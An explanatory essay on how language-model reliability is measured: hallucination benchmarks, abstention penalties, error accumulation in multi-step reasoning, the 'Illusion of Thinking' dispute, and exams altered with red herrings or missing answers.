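hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right in November 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of all the questions.

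The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had abstained on, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%, although it still gives 20 wrong answers.

In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1 of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that this version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without web search or other tools. Results depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

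On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

Opus 5.5 and Carbon had fairly close main scores, at 48 and 54, although the gap between 50% and 11% makes Opus 5.5 look much worse. The two measures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and Opus 5.5 about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus 5.5 was therefore more accurate but scored lower when a point was deducted for each wrong answer. The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini was similar.

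Scores have improved considerably since November 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test with the easy questions removed.

The test also counts toward a prominent ranking, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose a model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right and 175 wrong, and abstains on 175. It gets 6.5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it attempts ten more questions and gets eight of them right, it scores 6.58 and about 2.41. The total falls from 9 to 8.99, so even guesses with an 80% chance of being right slightly lower this model's score.

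This still covers only a small part of the index. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10% of it, and a model that abstains on a question there earns no points.

### What web search fixes

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, but many assistants can also look facts up, which lets them answer nearly all easy questions correctly. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

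*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions after each opening question. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. Judging software then looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks that the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if the software finds even one invented package or function in it.

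Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. (Here the rate is simply the share of claims, or of programming responses, that failed.)

The results for research papers show which errors search removed. Fan and colleagues published the total rate and the rate of bad references, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of claims with a genuine source that does not support them:

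| Model | Web search | Bad reference | Genuine reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the unsupported claims for Opus 4.5 but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can cite it correctly and still make up the details. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read online.

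Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. These changes are small, and the software that judged the claims is imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, the software agreed with them about the content 88% of the time, while they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both models are older than those in the AA-Omniscience figures.

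In conversations, models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first response, probably because they treated their own earlier text as a source.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a partly familiar name was enough to stop the model from declining to answer, as it does by default. A test made up entirely of invented names could therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

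### Would penalties help?

Test scores can't be the whole explanation, because developers already train models to abstain. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank abstaining above answering wrongly. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, and Opus 4.5 declined about a third, even though the main benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Guessing less doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and was no less accurate.

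Kalai and colleagues don't deny that such training works, but they claim that accuracy scores hold it back. The rates in late 2026 are compatible with that claim. They ranged from 4% to 59% among companies with similar technical means, which suggests that the amount of guessing is partly a choice. But the range doesn't show that benchmarks are the reason for that choice. A company may also want its assistant to answer more often because users prefer it.

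Users have some reason to reward guessing, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is unlikely to have known many of the answers. The consistency check also removed right answers. With the rule hidden, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 right answers per 100 questions along with 19 wrong ones, so the check was worth using only if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. The other three models lost fewer right answers for each wrong one removed.

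The harm a wrong answer does depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Faulty code may do almost no harm if software tests it before anyone uses it. A single penalty for every benchmark would therefore be a mistake, which is a good reason to state the penalty with each question.

Penalties are least effective against errors that a model is sure of. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer should still give it when the stated threshold is 90%. The consistency check also misses errors that a model repeats, like those Tan and colleagues studied. These probably account for some of the 9% to 20% of questions that the four models still got wrong after the check. The negative scores at higher penalties do at least show the overconfidence. A developer could then train a model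 to estimate its chances of being right more accurately, but stating a penalty in the prompt does not by itself improve those estimates.

Real users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks an assistant about a lift's weight limit will not usually add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the assistant has to work out how careful to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with hidden rules are closer to ordinary use in this respect. For simplicity, they also treat every response as right, wrong or an abstention, so a model gains nothing by following Yona and colleagues' recommendation to express doubt in the wording of an answer.

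## Multiplication and logic puzzles

Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication can work out 7 × 49 without having seen it before, whereas a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess or abstain. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models work out such products or recognise them from similar examples. They concluded that models mostly match patterns from their training data, and that this fails on larger problems. The paper started a debate about compositional tasks, in which each step depends on earlier ones. It tested models from early 2023, and later results have superseded its broadest conclusions.

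### Multiplying 7 by 49

Dziri and colleagues describe each problem as a computation graph. Its nodes are the numbers that come up in the calculation, and arrows connect each number to those computed from it. Written out in full, the school method for 7 × 49 gives 11 nodes:

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The digits of the two factors |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
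| 2 | 3, 6 | The last digit of 63, and the 6 to carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | The last digit of 34, and the 3 to carry |
| 5 | 343 | The three digits joined together |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from any input. The graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 5 here. Depth roughly measures how many steps must be done in sequence.

The width roughly measures how many values one must track at once. It is the number of nodes at the most common distance from an input, where each node's distance is the length of its shortest path. The 34 is only two steps from an input (4 to 28 to 34), the same distance as the 3 and the 6 that come from 63. No distance has more than three nodes, so the width is 3. Longer factors add more partial products and carries, which makes the graph deeper and wider.

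### Near perfect on familiar sizes

Multiplication was one of three tasks. Another was a logic puzzle about people living in a row of houses. Suppose Arnold, Eric and Peter live in a row of three houses. Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan lives next to the football fan. The tennis and football fans must occupy the middle house and one end, so Eric is at the other end. Arnold has the third house, so Eric has the first and Peter has the second. The last task was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible and no two are adjacent in the list. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

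ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

The models might have seen too few such problems in pretraining. Dziri and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications with correct answers, up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Results for the other tasks were similar. For example, after training on lists of up to five numbers, the model did badly on lists of six to ten.

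The researchers added every intermediate step to the training examples, but the model still failed on larger problems. They also continued training long after accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for answers with steps, but this didn't help either. They then trained a smaller model from scratch with one token per digit to test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens was causing the failures, as it may in letter counting. The smaller model failed even on three-digit multiplications, although its 90 million training examples included problems of up to four digits by four.

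The researchers estimated that training GPT-3 on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five digits would have cost about $12 million, or $700 million with the steps written out, which limited the experiments they could run.

### Reading off the last digit

Wrong answers were often partly right, and Dziri and colleagues used a formula to predict which parts. Relative information gain measures how much of the uncertainty about one digit of the answer, *Y*, disappears once some digits of the question, *X*, are known:

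RelativeIG(*Y*, *X*) = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average entropy of *Y* that remains when *X* is known. The result is 0 if *X* gives no information about *Y* and 1 if *X* completely determines *Y*.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. For two-digit numbers, the algebra is

(10*a* + *b*)(10*c* + *d*) = 100*ac* + 10(*ad* + *bc*) + *bd*

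Every term except *bd* is a multiple of 10, so the product ends in the same digit as *bd*. For example, 47 × 68 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Before either factor is known, the last digit of the product has an entropy of 3.03 bits. Knowing the last digit of one factor lowers this to an average of 2.36 bits, a relative gain of 0.22. Knowing both last digits lowers it to zero, a relative gain of 1.

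The first digits of the factors are nearly as informative about the start of the product, with a gain of 0.79. If one three-digit factor begins with 3 and the other with 6, the product lies between 180,000 and 278,901, so it begins with 1 or 2. The digits in between are harder to predict. The last digits of the factors give a gain of only about 0.1 for the second-to-last digit of the product, which also depends on a carry and on other digits.

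When GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong, they often still got the first and last digits right. They were also good at predicting the answer's length and the number of zeros at the end. These wrong answers look plausible because a reader who checks them by rounding the factors, or by multiplying the factors' last digits, will find nothing wrong.

All 1.8 million training answers were correct, so a model can learn this shortcut from error-free data. The rule for the last digit has no exceptions, unlike the link between surnames and birthplaces. But it covers only one digit, and a model can lower its training loss by learning it without learning how to carry.

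### Matching fragments of training examples

Dziri and colleagues also looked for signs that models reached correct answers by recombining pieces of training examples. In the calculation of 7 × 49, for example, the 34 and everything that leads to it (7, 4, 9, 63, 28 and the carried 6) form a fragment of the graph. The same fragment occurs in 7 × 849, which starts with the same steps. The researchers counted how often each such fragment in a model's written steps appeared in the training data.

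Fragments from problems the model answered correctly appeared significantly more often in the training data than fragments from problems it got wrong. The researchers took this as evidence of pattern matching, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that follows rules could show the same difference. If such a model slips and writes that 7 × 9 is 62, that fragment cannot match anything in error-free training data, so wrong answers would tend to have fewer matches. The model might also make fewer slips in steps that appeared more often in training.

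More of the wrong values came from earlier mistakes than from new ones, so the models could usually carry out a single step but could not combine many. The written steps also didn't always determine the answer. When GPT-3 had been trained on written steps for smaller problems and was then given four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the steps. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised some products in pretraining.

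### How errors accumulate

The paper argues theoretically that small errors compound. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of getting *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, that chance is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

Dziri and colleagues also allow for recovery. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let *c* be the largest chance that a later step leads from a wrong value back to the right one. As a task gets longer, the upper limit on the chance of a correct result approaches

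*c* / (*c* + ε)

"Faith and Fate" assumes that *c*, the chance of returning to a correct result after an error, is much smaller than ε, the chance of making an error at each step, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right result by luck. With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.01%, accuracy falls towards about 1% as the task gets longer. But a model that checks its work can find and correct its mistakes. If this raises *c* to 9%, accuracy stays at or above 90%, however long the task is. The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about the size of *c*.

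It also matters a great deal how small ε is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a given level *s*, assuming no recovery:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement that is barely visible on a short test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

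Their experiment shows that errors are not always independent either. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the conversation contained, the more new ones the models made, so they did worse than the simple formula predicts.

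Reasoning models did not have this problem. In a single response, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, though all of these models are now old.

Systems can also correct errors from outside the model. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model work out each move in a separate request, and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins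 with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99% and a lead of four votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in 96 million. The chance of finishing a million moves without an error is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. Their system completed more than a million steps without a mistake, using fairly small models that had no reasoning training.

Voting only works if the correct answer is the most common one. It wouldn't help with errors that a model repeats every time, like those that Tan and colleagues studied. People also had to divide the task into moves beforehand, which is easy for this puzzle but much harder for, say, a legal dispute.

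### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi had become a popular test a few months earlier, in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles and reported that the models failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Close to that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Even including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

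*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the experiment had confused reasoning with writing out long answers. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for only about 12 disks. Some models had stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long. In a small preliminary test, Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

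Lawsen also found a clear mistake in how Shojaee and colleagues scored another puzzle. In it, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the scoring still counted unsolved puzzles of that size as failures by the models.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had already failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255, so the output limit could not explain those results either. They rejected using programs because they wanted to test reasoning, and the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training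 data.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results partly supported each side. The model still had trouble at around eight disks even when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. But it reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

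Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, while Shojaee and colleagues were right that output limits don't explain the early errors. But neither these errors nor the sudden collapse show that the models could not reason. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate of 1% per move produces a steep fall:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move |
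|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

This also weakens a more recent argument. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond certain puzzle sizes. They expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. But on the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the accuracy of a careful solver who makes an occasional slip would collapse just as suddenly.

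A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also did far worse on short river crossings than on much longer Hanoi solutions. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, the river-crossing failures are partly due to sparse data.

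### Two-step questions without written steps

Most of these experiments measure only what a model writes. Lindsey and colleagues looked for composition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the methods they had applied to familiar names. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any steps. Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

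This is good evidence that the model combined two facts, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. But the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut and a two-step route at the same time.

Models do not learn this kind of composition easily. A November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested pretrained models on what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second group was born. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the Transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the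 researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Changing the wording or the answer format didn't help. The two results are compatible because these models had to find both facts in the prompt, whereas Claude had learned the facts about Dallas and Texas in training. Together, the results suggest that a model may be able to combine facts it has learned well and still fail to combine two it has just read.

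Special training can help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to train a model's internal states to carry intermediate results. On two-step questions, this method was about as accurate as written reasoning and faster. The problem now matters less for most users because a reasoning model can write down "Texas" before it looks for the capital.

### Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis

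By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that need far more than two steps. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that in July, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Two years earlier, Google's system took two to three days to solve four of that year's six problems.

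AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes results from the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

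The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

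### What remains of the 2023 claims

These results refute the broad claim that language models can only match fragments of their training data and so cannot carry out long, exact reasoning. Claude may well have taken many steps of its proof from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do. But nobody had combined those steps into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Dziri and colleagues thought models could not reliably combine steps.

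The error-accumulation argument also fails as a general limit, because it applies only to unchecked output. The proof is reliable because of Lean rather than because of Claude, but when software rejects a faulty step and the model can try again, *c* is no longer small. Dziri and colleagues limited their claims to models used without additions, and recommended combining them with planning modules and methods for revising their answers. That advice has held up better than their warning that models may be inherently limited.

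Training on correct answers to small problems doesn't guarantee that a model learns a rule that works on larger ones. The right tool can help, but more on some problems than others. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers gave an external memory to models of a different design from GPT-3's. These models could then solve logic problems with 1,000 connected steps, far larger than those they had trained on. The gain on the Tower of Hanoi was more limited.

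A model that has to answer immediately, without writing out its steps, can still fail on a problem that takes two steps. Long chains of unchecked steps also remain risky, even if the error rate per step is low.

The finding that a correct answer is weak evidence of correct working still stands. GPT-3 got some products right after writing faulty steps, and a model can get the last digit of any product right without being able to multiply. A high exam score is open to the same doubt until someone tests the model on changed questions.

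## Exams passed, and the same exams with small changes

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every state that used this form of the exam.

Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, disputed the ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that the 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom were repeating it after failing in July. GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall when compared with people who took it in July, and at about the 48th on the essays. He put it at about the 48th percentile overall when compared only with people who passed, and at about the 15th on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned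 how OpenAI had marked the essays.

Even with this correction, GPT-4 passed, but it is less clear what its pass shows. A person who answers a legal question correctly can usually answer it again with the names changed and an irrelevant detail added, so examiners seldom need to check. They do need to check a model, because it may have memorized the answer or learned a shortcut to it.

### Test questions in the training data

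When a test's questions are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 20 + 48, or 68, which is 8 points more than it would score on new questions of the same difficulty. Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but a reworded or translated copy is easy to miss.

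Exam scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Some of these questions dated from 2019, so they could have been in the training data of all four models. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models needed to have seen those questions to answer them correctly.

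One remedy is to keep some questions secret, as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* says the makers of that test do. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the test rather than the subject.

Another way to check for memorisation is to change the questions while keeping the skill they require. A model that has only memorised the answers should then fail. But its score may also drop because the change made the questions harder for anyone, or because a model that has the skill handles the new format badly.

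### Red herrings in economics problems

In the largest of these experiments, Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York at Albany, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer (*Wrong and More Confident*, 2026). Every problem had a second version with a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

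Akimitsu keeps the problems private to prevent contamination, but here is a much simpler example. A company with no competitors makes a product for $20 a unit and sells 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars. Its profit, (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), is highest at a price of $60. The red herring might be a sentence about the $500 the company spent redecorating its offices last year. The price doesn't change that expense, so the answer is still $60.

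Each model answered both versions of every problem, with and without the added instruction "Provide a complete explanation." It did this five times, in separate conversations. This made 45,600 planned responses, of which 45,402 could be scored. The shares of correct final answers were:

| Instruction | Original problem | With red herring | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 points |
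| Explain the answer | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 points |

Across both instructions, the red herring lowered the models' scores by an average of about 12 points, or roughly a fifth of their correct answers. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, and the largest drop was 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is well within chance.

Asking the models for an explanation raised accuracy on both versions, but it did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring. The models still did worse with both an explanation and a red herring than with neither.

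The benefit of explaining may be larger than the table suggests, because the models often explained their answers without being asked. The instruction raised the share of responses with an explanation from 58.3% to 92.8%, an increase of 34.5 points, and raised accuracy by 6.2 points. If the whole gain came from those additional explanations, explaining raised the accuracy of these responses by 6.2/34.5, or about 18 points. With the instruction, the cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents.

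### Wrong answers with coherent explanations

A second model, Grok 4.3, graded the explanations against worked solutions. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% without the red herring to 84.6% with it. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore miss most of the additional errors.

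Response times were not a warning sign either. With the red herring added, models that did not reason by default answered somewhat faster, and those that did reason by default took about as long as before.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The 17 models that reasoned by default lost 11.4 points, falling from 66.5% to 55.1%. The 16 that could reason but did not by default lost 12.8 points, and the five with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. The differences between the three groups are small enough to be due to chance.

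As a share of the answers a model originally got right, though, the losses look less equal. The models that reasoned by default lost about 17% of their correct answers, while those with no reasoning mode lost 31% because they had fewer correct answers to begin with. Even with the red herring, the reasoning models were more accurate on average than the models with no reasoning mode were without it, and within a fraction of a point of the middle group. This remaining accuracy probably matters more to someone choosing a model than the size of the drop.

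Akimitsu also reports that models with no reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers vary. If so, asking a model the same question several times would catch fewer errors in the first group, for the same reason that Tan and colleagues' repeated errors escaped detection. But the effect was very small. The red herring changed the consistency of either group's answers by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

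### What happened to confidence

The study's title overstates its results. Akimitsu had each model rate the difficulty of a problem from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation, without solving it, rather than asking how likely its answers were to be right. On average, the models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time by chance (*p* = 0.071), so it is weak evidence that the models became more confident. Because the ratings did not go up, they are better evidence that the models didn't recognise the red herring as an obstacle.

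The ratings were not much use for predicting mistakes. The models did about equally well on the two easiest-rated quarters of the problems, at 67% and 68%, and clearly worse only on the hardest-rated quarter, at 38%. The red herring also did the most damage where the models expected the least difficulty:

| Model's own rating of the original | Correct, original | Correct, with red herring | Never solved in the original version |
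|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

The cases in the last column partly explain this pattern, which would be worrying because people are least likely to check work that looks routine. If a model never solves a problem in its original form, a red herring cannot lower its score, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the link between perceived difficulty and damage was about half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

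### Why the red herrings worked

The models could often solve the problem without the extra passage, but they couldn't reliably ignore the passage when it was added. The drop therefore doesn't show that they lacked the economics. A confusing format can't easily explain it either, because the question, the answer and the way of giving it stayed the same. Deciding which facts matter is part of an economist's job, so failing to ignore the passage is a real weakness, even if the passage simply made the problem harder.

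Akimitsu goes further and concludes that the red herring separates models that recall a familiar pattern from models that work out the answer. That doesn't follow, because a person who works out the answer can also be misled about which facts to use. The study did not include people, so we don't know how many economics students would have made the same mistakes. It also didn't test an equally long but plainly irrelevant passage, which would have shown whether the misleading content or just the added length caused the mistakes.

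Contamination is not entirely ruled out either. Akimitsu argues that it cancels out, because a model that has memorised a problem has an advantage on both versions. But an extra passage could make a memorised problem harder to recognise, and part of the drop would then come from the model failing to recall the answer. The problems are based on exam questions that may have been public, though not in this form.

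The better models of mid-2026 showed little sign of losing this weakness. Across the 38 models, the size of the drop did not correlate with accuracy on the original problems. Among the most accurate models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the drop ranged from 2 to 23 points. Akimitsu did not test the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released. Claude Opus 4.7 also ran without its reasoning mode, because the study used each model's default settings.

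### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. They instructed all six models to reason step by step.

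These are the numbers of correct answers out of 68. The article is inconsistent about three of the models, so the last two columns give the drop according to its table and according to its text:

| Model | Original | Changed | Drop (table) | Drop (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 25 |
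| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 26 |

PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* uses the figures from the text. Either way, every model did worse, and Llama lost nearly half its correct answers.

Bedi told PsyPost that the most surprising result was how consistently the models' scores fell, including those of the reasoning models. The differences between the models seem at least as important. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, gave 6 and 11 fewer correct answers, while the others gave between 18 and 26 fewer. Since all six were told to reason step by step, the reasoning models' advantage probably came from their training or from other differences between the models. The evidence is weak because it covers only two reasoning models and 68 questions.

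Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine behind each question stayed the same, so a model that truly reasons should have scored the same. But the changed questions are harder in one respect, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires being sure that every listed treatment is wrong, not just comparing them to find the best. If the best next step is no longer on the list, a doctor might reasonably pick the second best. The clinician's check reduces this problem, but the researchers did not give the changed questions to a group of doctors, so it is unknown how much the change would affect people's scores.

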